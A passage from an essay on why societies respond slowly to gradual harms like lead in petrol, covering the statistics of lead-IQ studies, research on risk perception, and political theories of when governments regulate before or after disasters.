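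Glyphosate is similarly hard to study in people, because if the herbicide does cause some cases of non-Hodgkin lymphoma, doctors cannot tell which ones.

### How many children a study needs

Since nobody can identify the individual victims, researchers have to compare groups with enough children for the ordinary differences between children to average out. They usually plan for a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, which is an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size.

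A study comparing two equal groups needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15 ÷ *d*)² children in each, where *d* is the true difference in IQ points. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

| True difference in IQ | Children needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 35 |
| 5 points | 140 |
| 3 points | 390 |
| 1 point | 3,500 |

Halving the size of a loss quadruples the number of children needed to detect it. A study of 280 children can usually detect a five-point loss in IQ, but detecting a one-point loss requires about 7,000. If a smaller study finds no loss, that is only weak evidence against a loss of one point.

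Studying more children does not remove confounding, which arises when something associated with lead exposure also affects IQ. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues, 2005) pooled data on 1,333 children. Those whose mothers had less than 12 years of schooling had a median blood lead of 12 µg/dL and an average IQ of 90, compared with 5.5 µg/dL and 106 for those whose mothers had more than 12 years. Few researchers would attribute most of that IQ gap to lead. A study that ignored the mothers' education would attribute the effects of poverty to lead, and adding more children would make its estimate more precise without correcting the error.

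### Needleman's study of baby teeth

It was also hard to measure how much lead a child had taken in years earlier. ATSDR warns that neither blood nor bone lead can reliably show past peaks. A seven-year-old with a normal blood test might have swallowed a lot of lead at age two. Needleman avoided this problem by collecting milk teeth, which store lead as they grow and fall out anyway.

His team gathered teeth from more than 2,000 young schoolchildren in two towns near Boston and gave IQ tests to 58 children with high lead in their teeth and 100 with low lead. Comparing the extremes gave the largest difference in exposure for the fewest tests. The high-lead children averaged an IQ of 102.1 and the low-lead children 106.6, and the team could not explain the gap by any of the 39 other factors it examined. Teachers who did not know the results also rated the behaviour of all the children in the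 original group. The more lead a child had, the more likely the teacher was to describe the child as distractible or disorganised.

By the formula above, this study was small for detecting such an effect. With 58 children in one group and 100 in the other, it had only about a 44 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 4.5 points. Adjusting for family background raises that chance somewhat. Still, a study this small often reaches statistical significance only when chance has exaggerated the effect, so the estimate of 4.5 points may have been too high. The low-lead group had also been exposed to lead. Among children with earlier blood tests, the low group averaged about 24 µg/dL and the high group about 36, both levels that would alarm a doctor today.

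Critics, including the psychologist Claire Ernhart, objected that the team had excluded too many children, had not allowed properly for age, and had made so many comparisons that some were bound to look significant by chance. In 1983 an expert committee advising the EPA decided that the results neither supported nor refuted the case against lead. The criticisms were reasonable for a single study with a surprising result. Needleman reanalysed the data in 1985 to answer them, and the difference remained.

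He also followed 132 of the children for eleven years. Those with high lead levels in their teeth had about seven times the odds of dropping out of high school, although the confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 40.7, so the true figure is very uncertain. A chance difference in one set of IQ tests would be unlikely to show up again in school records a decade later, but confounding could produce both results, because a disadvantaged child usually stays disadvantaged.

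### Pooling seven groups of children

Lanphear's team dealt with the small numbers by combining studies. They approached all eight research groups that had begun following children from birth or infancy before 1995, and seven supplied data. Four of the seven were American and the others were from Mexico, Australia and Yugoslavia. The researchers adjusted for the mother's IQ and education, the child's birth weight and a score for the quality of the home. These adjustments reduced the apparent effect of lead by about 40 percent, but it remained substantial.

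| Rise in blood lead | IQ points lost | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 to 10 µg/dL | 3.9 | 2.4 to 5.3 |
| 10 to 20 µg/dL | 1.9 | 1.2 to 2.6 |
| 20 to 30 µg/dL | 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.5 |

These estimates also indicate how much a contaminated comparison group can mislead. Researchers who compared children at 20 µg/dL with "unexposed" children at 10 would find a loss of about two points, whereas a comparison with children at 2.4 would show a loss of nearly six.

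Ernhart had supplied the data from Cleveland but withdrew as a co-author because she disagreed with the conclusions about very low exposure. Ernhart (2006), in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children*, pointed out that only 103 of the children had blood lead that always stayed below 7.5 µg/dL, and that two thirds of those came from Rochester, New York. The researchers there had assessed home life when the children were two, several years before the IQ test. She also said that among the children with little lead, only one of the four measures of blood lead, the level around the time of the test, was significantly related to IQ. The team had chosen that measure for its main analysis.

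Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006) replied in *Lead and IQ in Children* that the whole group, including Ernhart, had agreed beforehand to use whichever measure predicted IQ best. This answers the suspicion that they chose the measure after seeing which one gave the results they wanted. But choosing the strongest predictor tends to produce an overestimate, even when everyone agrees to the rule in advance.

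In 2019, *Erratum*, by Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues, corrected mistakes in the Boston data. In the corrected data, blood lead in early childhood predicted IQ very slightly better than blood lead at the time of the test, so the original rule would have selected the early measure. That measure had given a smaller loss in the 2005 analysis, 4.4 points across the range of exposure instead of 7.1. This made the original choice harder to defend, but the team kept it because its estimate was more precise. The corrections made little difference to the results.

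Much of the remaining disagreement is about the shape of the curve relating blood lead to IQ. The pooled analysis used a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling of blood lead lowers IQ by the same number of points. A curve of that kind makes any harmful effect look steepest near zero. The team had other grounds for choosing it, since a more flexible curve had a similar shape. They also fitted a separate straight line to the 103 children with the least lead and found a loss of 2.9 IQ points per microgram per decilitre (µg/dL), compared with 0.16 for everyone else. At that rate, however, an extra 5 µg/dL would lower IQ by almost 15 points, about five times the loss on the team's own curve. A group of 103 children is too small to settle the shape of the curve.

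Van Landingham, Fuller and Schoof (2020) reanalysed the same children in *The effect of confounding variables in studies of lead exposure and IQ*. They estimated that a blood lead level of 10 µg/dL lowered IQ by 8.2 points using a logarithmic curve, but by 2.0 points using a straight line. They had no doubt that lead lowers IQ, but they thought the data could not support a reliable estimate below 5 µg/dL, where there were few children and small errors in measuring a mother's IQ could obscure the effect of lead.

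Sell, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) produced the newest estimate, in *Quantifying uncertainty*, by combining 12 studies, most of them of children with less than 2 µg/dL of lead in their blood. A doubling of blood lead was associated with a loss of about 1.7 IQ points, close to the 1.9 in the earlier pooled analysis by Lanphear's team. The two estimates are not fully independent, because one of the 12 studies reanalysed data from the same children. Results varied widely across the studies. Two studies in Italy and Canada, where the children had around 1 µg/dL, found no effect, perhaps because the children's levels differed too little to reveal one. The less precise studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when researchers leave null results unpublished.

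The evidence that lead does harm below 10 µg/dL is therefore strong. The claim that the first few micrograms per decilitre do the most damage is plausible, but it depends on data from a small number of children and on which curve is fitted to the data.

### The falling standard

The level at which American health authorities consider a child's blood lead too high kept falling after it reached 10 µg/dL.

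| From | Level in children (µg/dL) |
|---|---|
| 1960s | 60 |
| 1971 | 40 |
| 1978 | 30 |
| 1985 | 25 |
| 1991 | 10 |
| 2012 | 5 |
| 2021 | 3.5 |

A blood lead level of 35 µg/dL in a child was considered acceptable in 1969 and is ten times the current figure of 3.5. Until 1991, officials lowered the level as researchers found harm at smaller doses. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention chose the later figures, 5 and 3.5, because only about 2.5 percent of young American children had more lead than that. These figures are used to identify the most exposed children and do not mark a safe dose. Britain had used population surveys less helpfully, setting an action level of 25 µg/dL in 1982 because nearly everyone was already below it, according to Needleman and Gee's chapter.

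Even though nobody has found a threshold, regulators can specify a loss, such as one IQ point, and calculate the dose that would cause it. *An international pooled analysis for obtaining a benchmark dose* applies this method to the data from the seven groups of children. The method doesn't require regulators to call any dose harmless, but the result still depends on the shape of the dose-response curve at low doses.

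Researchers could study such low levels only because lead was being phased out of petrol. In the late 1970s, 78 percent of American children aged one to five had at least 10 µg/dL of lead in their blood, so few had much less. The comparison group that Kehoe had looked for in Mexico became available in American cities only after the government had begun to act.

### Many people at small risk

Doctors who test children's blood and treat those above the standard help the children with the most lead, but may leave most of the damage untreated. Rose argued in 1985 that a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. He gave the example of Down's syndrome. Women over 40 had a far higher risk of having an affected baby than women under 30, but they had so few babies that they accounted for only 13 percent of cases, while women under 30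 accounted for half.

The same arithmetic can apply to lead. In the early 1990s, 4.4 percent of young American children had blood lead levels of at least 10 µg/dL. Imagine 100,000 children, of whom 4,400 average 15 µg/dL and the rest average 3. The curve from Lanphear's team implies that each child in the smaller group loses about 5 IQ points and each of the others about 0.6, counting only the loss above 2.4 µg/dL. The smaller group loses about 22,000 points in total, and the larger group about 58,000. A programme that prevented all the loss in the high-lead group would therefore leave nearly three quarters of the total.

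This result depends on the disputed part of the curve. On the straight line that Van Landingham and colleagues fitted, the two groups' losses are about equal. If lead did no harm below 5 µg/dL, the high-lead children would account for all of the loss.

Rose used the term "prevention paradox" for one consequence of his argument, that a measure that does a great deal of good for a population may offer very little to each person in it. Bringing all 100,000 children down to 2.4 µg/dL would save about 80,000 IQ points, but most families would gain roughly half a point per child, too little for any parent to notice.

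## How people judge sudden and gradual dangers

Parents cannot worry about a loss of half an IQ point that they haven't noticed. Published research can alert them to it, but several psychological experiments suggest that gradual dangers still trouble people less than sudden ones. Most of these experiments were about causes of death, charity appeals, money and the weather, so applying them to lead or mercury assumes that people judge poisons in a similar way. Surveys about chemicals found that the public feared small doses more than toxicologists did.

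### Misjudged causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people in Oregon to estimate how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. They recruited one group of 39 people through a university newspaper and told them, as a starting point, that road accidents killed 50,000 a year.

| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Typical estimate |
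|---|---|---|
| **Tornadoes** | 90 | 688 |
| **Floods** | 205 | 863 |
| **Asthma** | 1,886 | 769 |
| **Tuberculosis** | 3,690 | 966 |
| **Homicide** | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| **Diabetes** | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| **Stroke** | 209,100 | 10,668 |

The group overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. People with only a vague idea of the numbers would do this, because they would guess a moderate number for every cause. But vagueness can't explain why the group thought floods killed more people than asthma, when asthma killed nine times as many. They also thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed 15 times as many.

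Newspapers may have contributed to these errors. The researchers went through 184 days of the local newspaper from 1975 and found reports of 715 deaths from accidents and 111 from disease. The newspaper reported 278 homicides and 29 suicides, although suicide was more common, and no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer. Psychologists use the term "availability heuristic" for judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A reader who judged from the newspaper in this way would make roughly the same mistakes as the Oregon group. Readers' perceptions could also influence the coverage, since editors choose stories that they expect readers to find striking.

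Warning people about the bias did not help. The researchers told 30 students that publicity and vivid memories could distort their answers, but these students did no better than 22 others who got no warning. In a second attempt, students saw earlier participants' wrong answers and tried to improve on them. Those who had read an explanation of the bias improved 54 percent of the answers, compared with 52 percent for those who had not read it.

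Leaded petrol fits this pattern in one respect. The deaths of five refinery workers within days of one another made news in 1924, but a slow rise in everybody's blood lead gave reporters no event to cover. However, the experiment doesn't show that people underestimate slow causes of death in general. Compared with other causes of similar frequency, the participants overestimated cancer, which is usually slow, and underestimated lightning. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that people underestimate asthma partly because most people who have it survive. None of the 41 causes was long-term exposure to a chemical, and doctors would rarely have recorded such a cause anyway.

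### Dread and the unknown

People's fear of a danger depends on more than how many deaths they think it causes. In the late 1970s Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first, although they thought it killed very few people in an ordinary year. Members of a business and professional club ranked it eighth, and risk experts ranked it much lower.

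Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) argued for studying such judgements with the psychometric model, in which participants rate each hazard on characteristics such as whether people choose to run the risk, whether it could kill many at once and whether the harm is delayed. Many of these ratings rise and fall together, so researchers can use a statistical technique, factor analysis, to reduce them to two main dimensions. A hazard scores high on "dread" if people find it frightening, uncontrollable, deadly and potentially catastrophic. It scores high on "unknown" if it is new, invisible, poorly understood and slow to cause harm. The more people dread a hazard, the riskier they generally consider it and the more strictly they want the government to regulate it.

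The model gives mixed support to the idea that people neglect gradual harm. A danger that could kill thousands in one night, such as the gas leak at Bhopal, is likely to score higher on dread than car exhaust. But people don't seem to find delay itself reassuring, since hazards with delayed effects also tend to be new and invisible, which can make them more alarming. Pesticides, one of the hazards participants rated, scored fairly high on both dimensions.

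The model also suggests how a slow poison could become less frightening as exposure to it rises. Leaded petrol was new and mysterious in 1924. By 1950 it was in most American cars, and drivers had bought it for years without falling visibly ill. If familiarity makes a hazard seem less unknown, Americans may have worried less about lead as they breathed more of it. This is a guess, because nobody ran a survey of this kind on leaded petrol in either period. The model also describes average ratings of different hazards, so it can't show that one person's fear of a hazard would fade with familiarity.

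### Identified and statistical victims

The victims of a sudden disaster can usually be identified, while diffuse harm is often known only through an estimate of how many people it has affected. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tested whether this difference affects how much people give to charity.

In one study, researchers paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each for answering an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter asking for donations to Save the Children. Some letters contained statistics about hunger in Africa, and others had a photograph and a short description of one little girl. The researchers told half of the participants beforehand that people tend to react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. Participants who weren't told this gave an average of $1.17 after reading the statistics and $2.83 after reading about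 the girl. Those who were told gave $1.26 and $1.36, so the information made giving more consistent almost entirely by reducing donations for the girl.

This experiment doesn't show that identification alone matters, because a photograph differs from a table of statistics in other ways too. Small and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that came closer. Letters from a housing charity said either that it had already chosen a family to receive a house or that it would choose one later. Neither version identified the family. People gave more when the charity had already chosen. If that result applies to regulation, limits on lead are at a disadvantage, because nobody can name the children they protect.

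The size of the population may matter too. Ten deaths cause great concern in a village of 200 people but seem like very few in a country of many millions. Spreading the same amount of harm over more people could therefore reduce concern about it, even if everyone knew the total.

The evidence on identified victims is weaker than its fame suggests. Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the Save the Children experiment with about 1,000 people and found no difference in donations between the girl and the statistics. The donations were hypothetical, which may explain some of the discrepancy, but Maier's team also found signs that researchers had published successful experiments more often than failures. At Minamata, identified victims did not bring quick action either.

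### How much people discount the future

Many people would rather have $250 today than $300 in a year. Someone who finds the two equally attractive has a discount rate of 20 percent a year, because an extra $50 makes up for the wait. Economists often discount all future costs and benefits in this way when they evaluate policies. A regulator who applied a rate of 6 percent to deaths from asbestos would count a death 30 years from now as 1 ÷ 1.06³⁰, or about 17 percent, of a death today.

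In three studies, Hardisty and Weber (2009), in *Discounting Future Green*, found little evidence that ordinary people discount harm to their health or surroundings this steeply. Such discounting would help to explain why people tolerate slow poisons. In the first study, they analysed answers from 65 Americans recruited online. Participants chose between winning $250 now and a different amount in a year, and between paying a parking fine now and paying it later. They also made similar choices about the environment, such as cleaner air for 21 days starting now or for 35 days starting in a year.

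Across the three studies, which used delays of one or ten years, the researchers found no significant difference between how much people discounted environmental outcomes and how much they discounted money. They had expected people to discount environmental outcomes less. Whether an outcome was good or bad mattered more. People discounted future losses less than future gains, and losses of health least of all. One likely reason is that people prefer to get unpleasant things over with. A delayed illness therefore still seemed bad to them, contrary to the simple explanation of slow response.

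Gong, Krantz and Weber, in *Why Chinese Discount Future Financial and Environmental Gains but not Losses*, also found that people discounted gains more than losses. But their participants discounted the practical benefits of the environment more than money, so whether people discount environmental benefits more or less than money may depend on the kind of benefit.

Hardisty and Weber asked people to compare an immediate loss with a later loss of the same kind. A slow poison presents a different choice, such as whether to pay more for petrol now to protect a child's IQ in ten years. The cost comes first, and some of the harm falls on other people's children. People might make that choice badly even if they discount their own future illnesses very little.

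### Getting used to gradual change

A change can also go unnoticed because people keep updating their idea of what is normal. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, using 2.18 billion messages that US Twitter users posted between 2014 and 2016. They compared each county's weekly temperatures with its average for the same week in the 1980s, then counted how often people mentioned the weather.

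People commented more on the weather when it was unusual for the place and time of year. But after about five years of unusually cold weather in the same season, they no longer found it worth mentioning. The researchers estimated that people's idea of normal weather came mainly from what they had experienced two to eight years earlier. The researchers then used this estimate to project how the American climate would seem to people if greenhouse gas emissions stayed very high. Temperatures would rise a great deal over the century, but in about a quarter of years the weather would still seem cooler than people expected.

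The team also examined messages that did not mention the weather, to find out whether people had stopped minding it. Extreme temperatures still made these messages more negative after people had stopped talking about them, so the weather was apparently still making people unhappy when it no longer surprised them.

Moore and colleagues suggest that other chronic environmental problems could escape attention in the same way. This may be true of city smog, which people can see and smell. It applies less well to low doses of lead or methylmercury, because nobody can sense them to begin with. The closest parallel in the history of lead is Robert Kehoe, who took typical lead levels to be natural, as the Twitter users took recent weather to be normal.

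Presentation can make a gradual change easier to notice. Grace Liu and colleagues tested this with nearly 800 people in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025). In the main experiment, participants read about a fictional town with cold winters where people skated on the lake. Half saw a graph of average winter temperatures over 80 years, and the others saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers matched the two data sets to show equally strong trends.

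According to SciCommBites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*, people who saw the freezing graph rated climate change's impact on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.6 among those who saw the temperature graph. They also thought the temperature had risen more, although their graph contained no temperatures. The ratings differed similarly when the graphs used data from real lakes.

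In a further experiment with about 400 people, 73 percent of those who saw the freezing graph thought there had been a sudden shift, compared with 56 percent of those who saw temperatures, although the underlying change was gradual in both cases. The difference might also come from the subject, because the end of skating is easier to care about than a slightly warmer winter. The researchers acknowledge this possibility in *Informing the Boiling Frog*. They asked only for opinions, so the experiments don't show that a more striking graph would lead anyone to act.

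Health officials already use a yes-or-no measure for lead when they count children whose blood lead is above a set level. If the finding carries over to lead, which these experiments did not test, people would be more alarmed to hear that 25,000 more children now have an IQ below 70 than that the average IQ has fallen by five points, even though both describe the same loss.

### The public's fear of chemicals

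Surveys of attitudes to chemicals are strong evidence that people care about small, gradual exposures. In *Intuitive Toxicology*, a shortened version of a 1992 paper, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic compared the answers of 170 members of the American Society of Toxicology with those of 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. A basic principle of toxicology is that the dose determines whether a substance is harmful. The residents accepted this for prescription drugs, but tended to see other chemicals as either safe or dangerous, whatever the dose.

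Forty percent of the residents said they did everything they could to avoid chemicals in daily life. Fewer than half recognised that exposure to a cancer-causing chemical does not make a person *likely* to get cancer, and in a national sample fewer than a quarter did. Thirty percent did not agree that a 1 in 10 million lifetime risk of cancer from a chemical was too small to worry about. If all 340 million Americans faced that risk, about 34 would get cancer from the chemical over their lifetimes.

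In *Intuitive Toxicology II*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues found much the same in Canada in the early 1990s. They surveyed 1,506 members of the public by telephone and 150 toxicologists by post about 38 hazards, ranging from cigarettes to tap water. For 36 of these, the public was more likely than the toxicologists to call the hazard a "high risk". Only 31 percent of the toxicologists had returned the questionnaire, so the sample may not represent the profession well, but many of the differences were large.

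| Statement | Public who agreed | Toxicologists who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| An animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's | 60% | 66% |
| If a chemical causes cancer in animals, it will probably do so in humans | 82% | 51% |
| Natural chemicals are less harmful than man-made ones | 56% | 9% |

The survey answers about animal studies suggest that when a laboratory reports tumours in rats given glyphosate, most of the public will conclude that it causes cancer in people, while toxicologists will be divided. Expertise may not be the only reason for the toxicologists' caution. In the American survey, 22 percent of industry toxicologists accepted that a chemical that causes cancer in animals would do so in humans, compared with about half of those in universities and government. The gap was smaller in Canada. Industry toxicologists also had different professional experience,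 so Slovic and colleagues could not say how much of the gap came from employers' interests.

The public's view that any trace of a chemical is dangerous would have been a better guide to lead than Kehoe's threshold of 80 µg/dL. This doesn't mean that people knew more about lead than Kehoe did, because the same view is wrong about many other substances. It also doesn't help a regulator decide which substances to deal with first.

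People fear some slow dangers more than others. Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions* describes a 1987 EPA study in which experts put indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of a list of 31 environmental problems. Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer after many years. In opinion polls from about the same time, the public ranked indoor air pollution much lower and was most concerned about chemical waste and water pollution. Radon and buried waste both do most of their harm slowly, so speed can't explain why people feared the waste more. They may have been angrier about a danger that a company had created than about one that came from the soil under their homes.

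The surveys can't show that people worried about leaded exhaust when it was new, because they date from long after the main decisions about leaded petrol. By the late 1980s Americans had heard about pesticides, asbestos and leaking waste dumps for years, and this publicity may have created much of the fear. People in 1930 might have answered differently. The surveys do show that people can be very afraid of a gradual, invisible danger.

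Fear on its own also does little to remove a chemical from use. Many people in the Portland survey wanted to reduce chemical risks at any cost, but answering a questionnaire did not require them to pay or act. Somebody worried about glyphosate in food can buy organic bread. A driver worried about lead in the 1950s might have found a station that sold unleaded petrol, but would still have breathed other drivers' exhaust. Only a government could protect that driver, and the experiments did not measure what makes governments act. Perception may help to explain why a refinery disaster gets more attention than street dust, but it can't explain why pesticides stayed on sale in countries where most people were afraid of them.

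## Why governments act after disasters and less often before them

Thomas Midgley expected leaded petrol to earn $36 million a year, or roughly 32 cents for each person in the United States. If the lead had done a dollar's worth of harm to each person every year, the total harm would have been about three times the profit. But nobody would have travelled to Washington over a dollar, while General Motors and its partners had millions of dollars at stake.

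### Concentrated costs and diffuse benefits

The economist Mancur Olson explained this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Cleaner air benefits everybody who breathes it, including people who did nothing to help. Each person is therefore better off leaving the campaigning to others, and in a large population one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference. A company that stands to lose millions from a new limit may gain by hiring a lobbyist even if it pays the full cost itself, and a few companies can easily agree to share the bill.

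The legal scholar Cary Coglianese adds that voters have little incentive to learn about policy proposals, which makes it hard for them to punish politicians who act against their interests. Businesses with large stakes often win, though not always, and their stakes grow with time. The European Environment Agency notes in its 2013 case studies that companies that make a huge initial investment in a technology tend to recover the money before anybody seriously reduces the risk.

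The political scientist James Q. Wilson developed the idea in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) by asking whether the costs and benefits of a policy fall on a few people or on many. Some of the examples below come from the teaching notes *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

| Costs | Benefits | Wilson's term | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest-group politics | Telecommunications rules |
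| Concentrated | Dispersed | Entrepreneurial politics | Closing a tax loophole; limiting lead in petrol |
| Dispersed | Concentrated | Client politics | River and harbour projects |
| Dispersed | Dispersed | Majoritarian politics | Old-age pensions |

Wilson thought that governments could limit pollution if somebody, such as a campaigner or an ambitious senator, roused people who would not organise by themselves. He called this kind of politics "entrepreneurial" because it depends on such a person. A scandal or a disaster makes it easier to rouse people. His evidence was fairly thin, however. According to DeLong, in *Models of Regulation*, Wilson's book covers nine regulatory programmes, and Wilson acknowledged that he had no particular method for choosing them. They can illustrate his categories but can't show how often the categories predict what governments do.

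The theory also concerns how widely harm is spread rather than how fast it occurs, so it predicts slow action on gradual harm only when that harm is diffuse. PFAS, a family of industrial chemicals that hardly break down, are a useful test because they do their damage slowly but reach especially high levels in the drinking water of towns near some factories. Sunderland and Wagner credit those communities with bringing PFAS to public attention. In Parkersburg, West Virginia, the lawyer Rob Bilott sued DuPont on the residents' behalf. In 2016 the EPA lowered its advisory level for drinking water from 400 nanograms per litre to 70. The victims at Minamata were concentrated too, but their whole town depended on the company they faced.

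### How public attention rises and falls

Many people who would never join a campaign pay attention after a disaster, at least for a while. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" (listed in Peters and Hogwood, *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, 1985). At first, a problem exists but the public takes little interest. Next come "alarmed discovery" and enthusiasm for solving it quickly. People then realise what a solution would cost, their interest gradually declines, and the problem drops out of view, often unsolved.

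The leaded petrol controversy of 1924 to 1926 followed this course closely. The refinery deaths alarmed the public and cities banned the fuel, but New York State relented after about three months. By January 1926, when the Surgeon General's committee asked for further research at public expense, more than a year had passed since the deaths. Sales resumed that year, and the government never carried out the research.

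Downs thought this was most likely to happen when a problem hurt a minority much more than everyone else, when the arrangements that caused it benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and when it was not exciting enough to stay in the news. Exhaust lead met the last two conditions. It met the first less well because it harmed nearly everyone, though few people knew that.

Peters and Hogwood tested part of the theory by comparing public concern about issues with the activity of government organisations. Activity peaked at the same time as public concern or immediately afterwards. This is consistent with public concern pushing governments to act, although official activity also produces news, which may keep people concerned. Either way, campaigners have limited time to get something lasting passed.

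### Disasters and laws already in draft

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why some campaigners succeed in that time. He described three largely independent "streams": problems competing for officials' attention, proposed solutions, and politics, including elections and the national mood. A proposal has its best chance when all three come together. Officials may learn of a problem from statistics, but Kingdon thought statistics often weren't enough to put it on the political agenda without a focusing event, a sudden, visible disaster.

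Thomas Birkland made the definition stricter in 1997 so that researchers could test it. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, sets out his conditions. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, it must harm a particular place or group or reveal the possibility of such harm, and policymakers and the public must learn of it at practically the same time. A slow poison does harm but usually meets none of the other conditions. The last condition may matter more than it appears to, because a company or agency that knows about a danger years before the public has time to prepare its defence.

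Three disasters show how this can work.

In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, an infection medicine that a Tennessee company had made with a poisonous solvent. No law required the company to test it for safety. A bill to strengthen the drug laws had been before Congress since 1933. It became law in June 1938, after the deaths led Congress to add a requirement that manufacturers show a new drug was safe before selling it. The Senate had approved earlier versions of the bill, so some reform might have come anyway.

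In December 1952, smoke from coal fires built up over London for five days in cold, still air. Officials first put the deaths at about 4,000, and some later estimates are three times as high. Manchester had already obtained powers in 1946 to create smokeless zones, but even after the London smog the government was slow to act. It appointed a committee in 1953, and Parliament passed the Clean Air Act in 1956, after a backbench MP had introduced his own bill. The Act let councils restrict smoke from household chimneys, which also made the air healthier on ordinary winter days.

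Union Carbide, the company responsible for the leak at Bhopal, India, in December 1984, was American. In August 1985 a smaller leak from its plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital. Several states and cities already had "right-to-know" laws about hazardous chemicals, and Congress passed a national one in 1986. It required factories to tell local officials what hazardous chemicals they kept. They also had to report how much of certain toxic substances they released each year, including in routine operation, but the law did not limit those releases.

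All three laws went beyond preventing a repeat of the same accident, and the British and American pollution laws also dealt with everyday exposure. A sudden disaster can therefore lead to a law that also helps the victims of gradual harm. But these cases are famous because a law followed, so we can't use them to judge how often disasters have this effect.

DeLeo and colleagues suggest that suddenness also helps because the officials responsible can blame chance for an event that seems unforeseeable. Officials lack this excuse when they restrict a product that the government has allowed for thirty years, because people will ask why it did not act earlier.

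### Whether voters reward prevention

Politicians might still prevent harm without a disaster if voters rewarded them for it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether voters do so for floods, storms and other natural disasters in the United States. They compared presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 counties with federal spending on disaster relief and on preparedness, such as flood defences. They looked at changes within each county, so that lasting differences between counties would not distort the results, and allowed for the national swing at each election.

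US voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief, but spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there. Each extra vote took an estimated $27,000 of relief. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

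Acting less often before disasters than after them looks like a poor use of money. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1 percent more on preparedness over two four-year election cycles, or $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 percent. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the extra spending saved about $49.4 million, or $7.37 per dollar. When they included later cycles and made deductions for interest and wear on flood defences, they estimated savings of about $15 per dollar.

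The estimate's margin of error implies a first-cycle saving of between about $1.60 and $13 per dollar spent. The estimate is also an average, and the next dollar would probably save less because governments tend to do the most urgent projects first. But even the low end of the range would justify spending more.

The researchers found little evidence that impatience explained the voters' behaviour, since relief in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief spread over three years. Who received the money mattered more. Payments to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops, won votes, whereas money for collective purposes such as clearing debris did not. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the study could not show whether voters would reward preventive measures that paid them directly, which a limit on lead in petrol would not have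 done.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, object that votes are a poor guide to what people want, because voters may not know what a government has spent on prevention. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021, and 69 percent said the government should put prevention ahead of relief, while 20 percent preferred relief. The respondents also rated imaginary governors, some of whom had raised spending on prevention or relief and had to increase taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it. Raising prevention spending improved a governor's rating 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending.

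People may judge an imaginary governor more generously than a real one, and the sample was not random, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, American voters approved 82 percent of the statewide referendums on disaster prevention that legislatures put to them, compared with 75 percent of those on all subjects. Only 11 were on disaster prevention, so the difference means little, but voters were clearly willing to support prevention.

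Both papers cite a 2006 referendum in which Californians approved $4.1 billion for flood control, with 64 percent in favour. Gilens and colleagues take the result as evidence that people will pay for prevention. Healy and Malhotra note that experts had been warning about California's levees for some time and that the measure's supporters appealed to memories of Hurricane Katrina, which had flooded New Orleans the year before. Both could be right, because people may be willing to pay for prevention when asked directly, and a disaster gives politicians a reason to ask.

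That willingness may not last long enough to finish the work. After Hurricane Betsy hit New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began improving the city's levees and expected to finish in 1978. It later postponed completion to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still unfinished when Katrina struck in 2005. Healy and Malhotra also report that 30 percent of New Orleans residents put levee repairs among their top two priorities in late 2006, but by mid-2008 only 2 percent called flood protection their top concern. The real fall is probably smaller, because the first figure includes people's second choices.

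The main lesson for slow poisons is that prevention needs publicity. Floods return often enough for people to see that a levee has held, but a politician who voted for a limit on lead has no similar event to show that the limit worked.

### The EPA's "Unfinished Business"

If public attention guides governments, their priorities should match people's worries better than they match experts' estimates of risk. In *Unfinished Business* (1987), EPA experts ranked 31 environmental problems, and the study compared their rankings with opinion polls and the agency's programmes. The rankings differed greatly from both. The table combines summaries by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, and Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, a campaigning newsletter.

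| Problem | Public concern | EPA experts' view of the risk | Attention from the EPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazardous waste** | High | Relatively low | Large |
| **Pesticides** | Medium | Higher | Much smaller |
| **Indoor air pollution** | Low | Higher | Much smaller |

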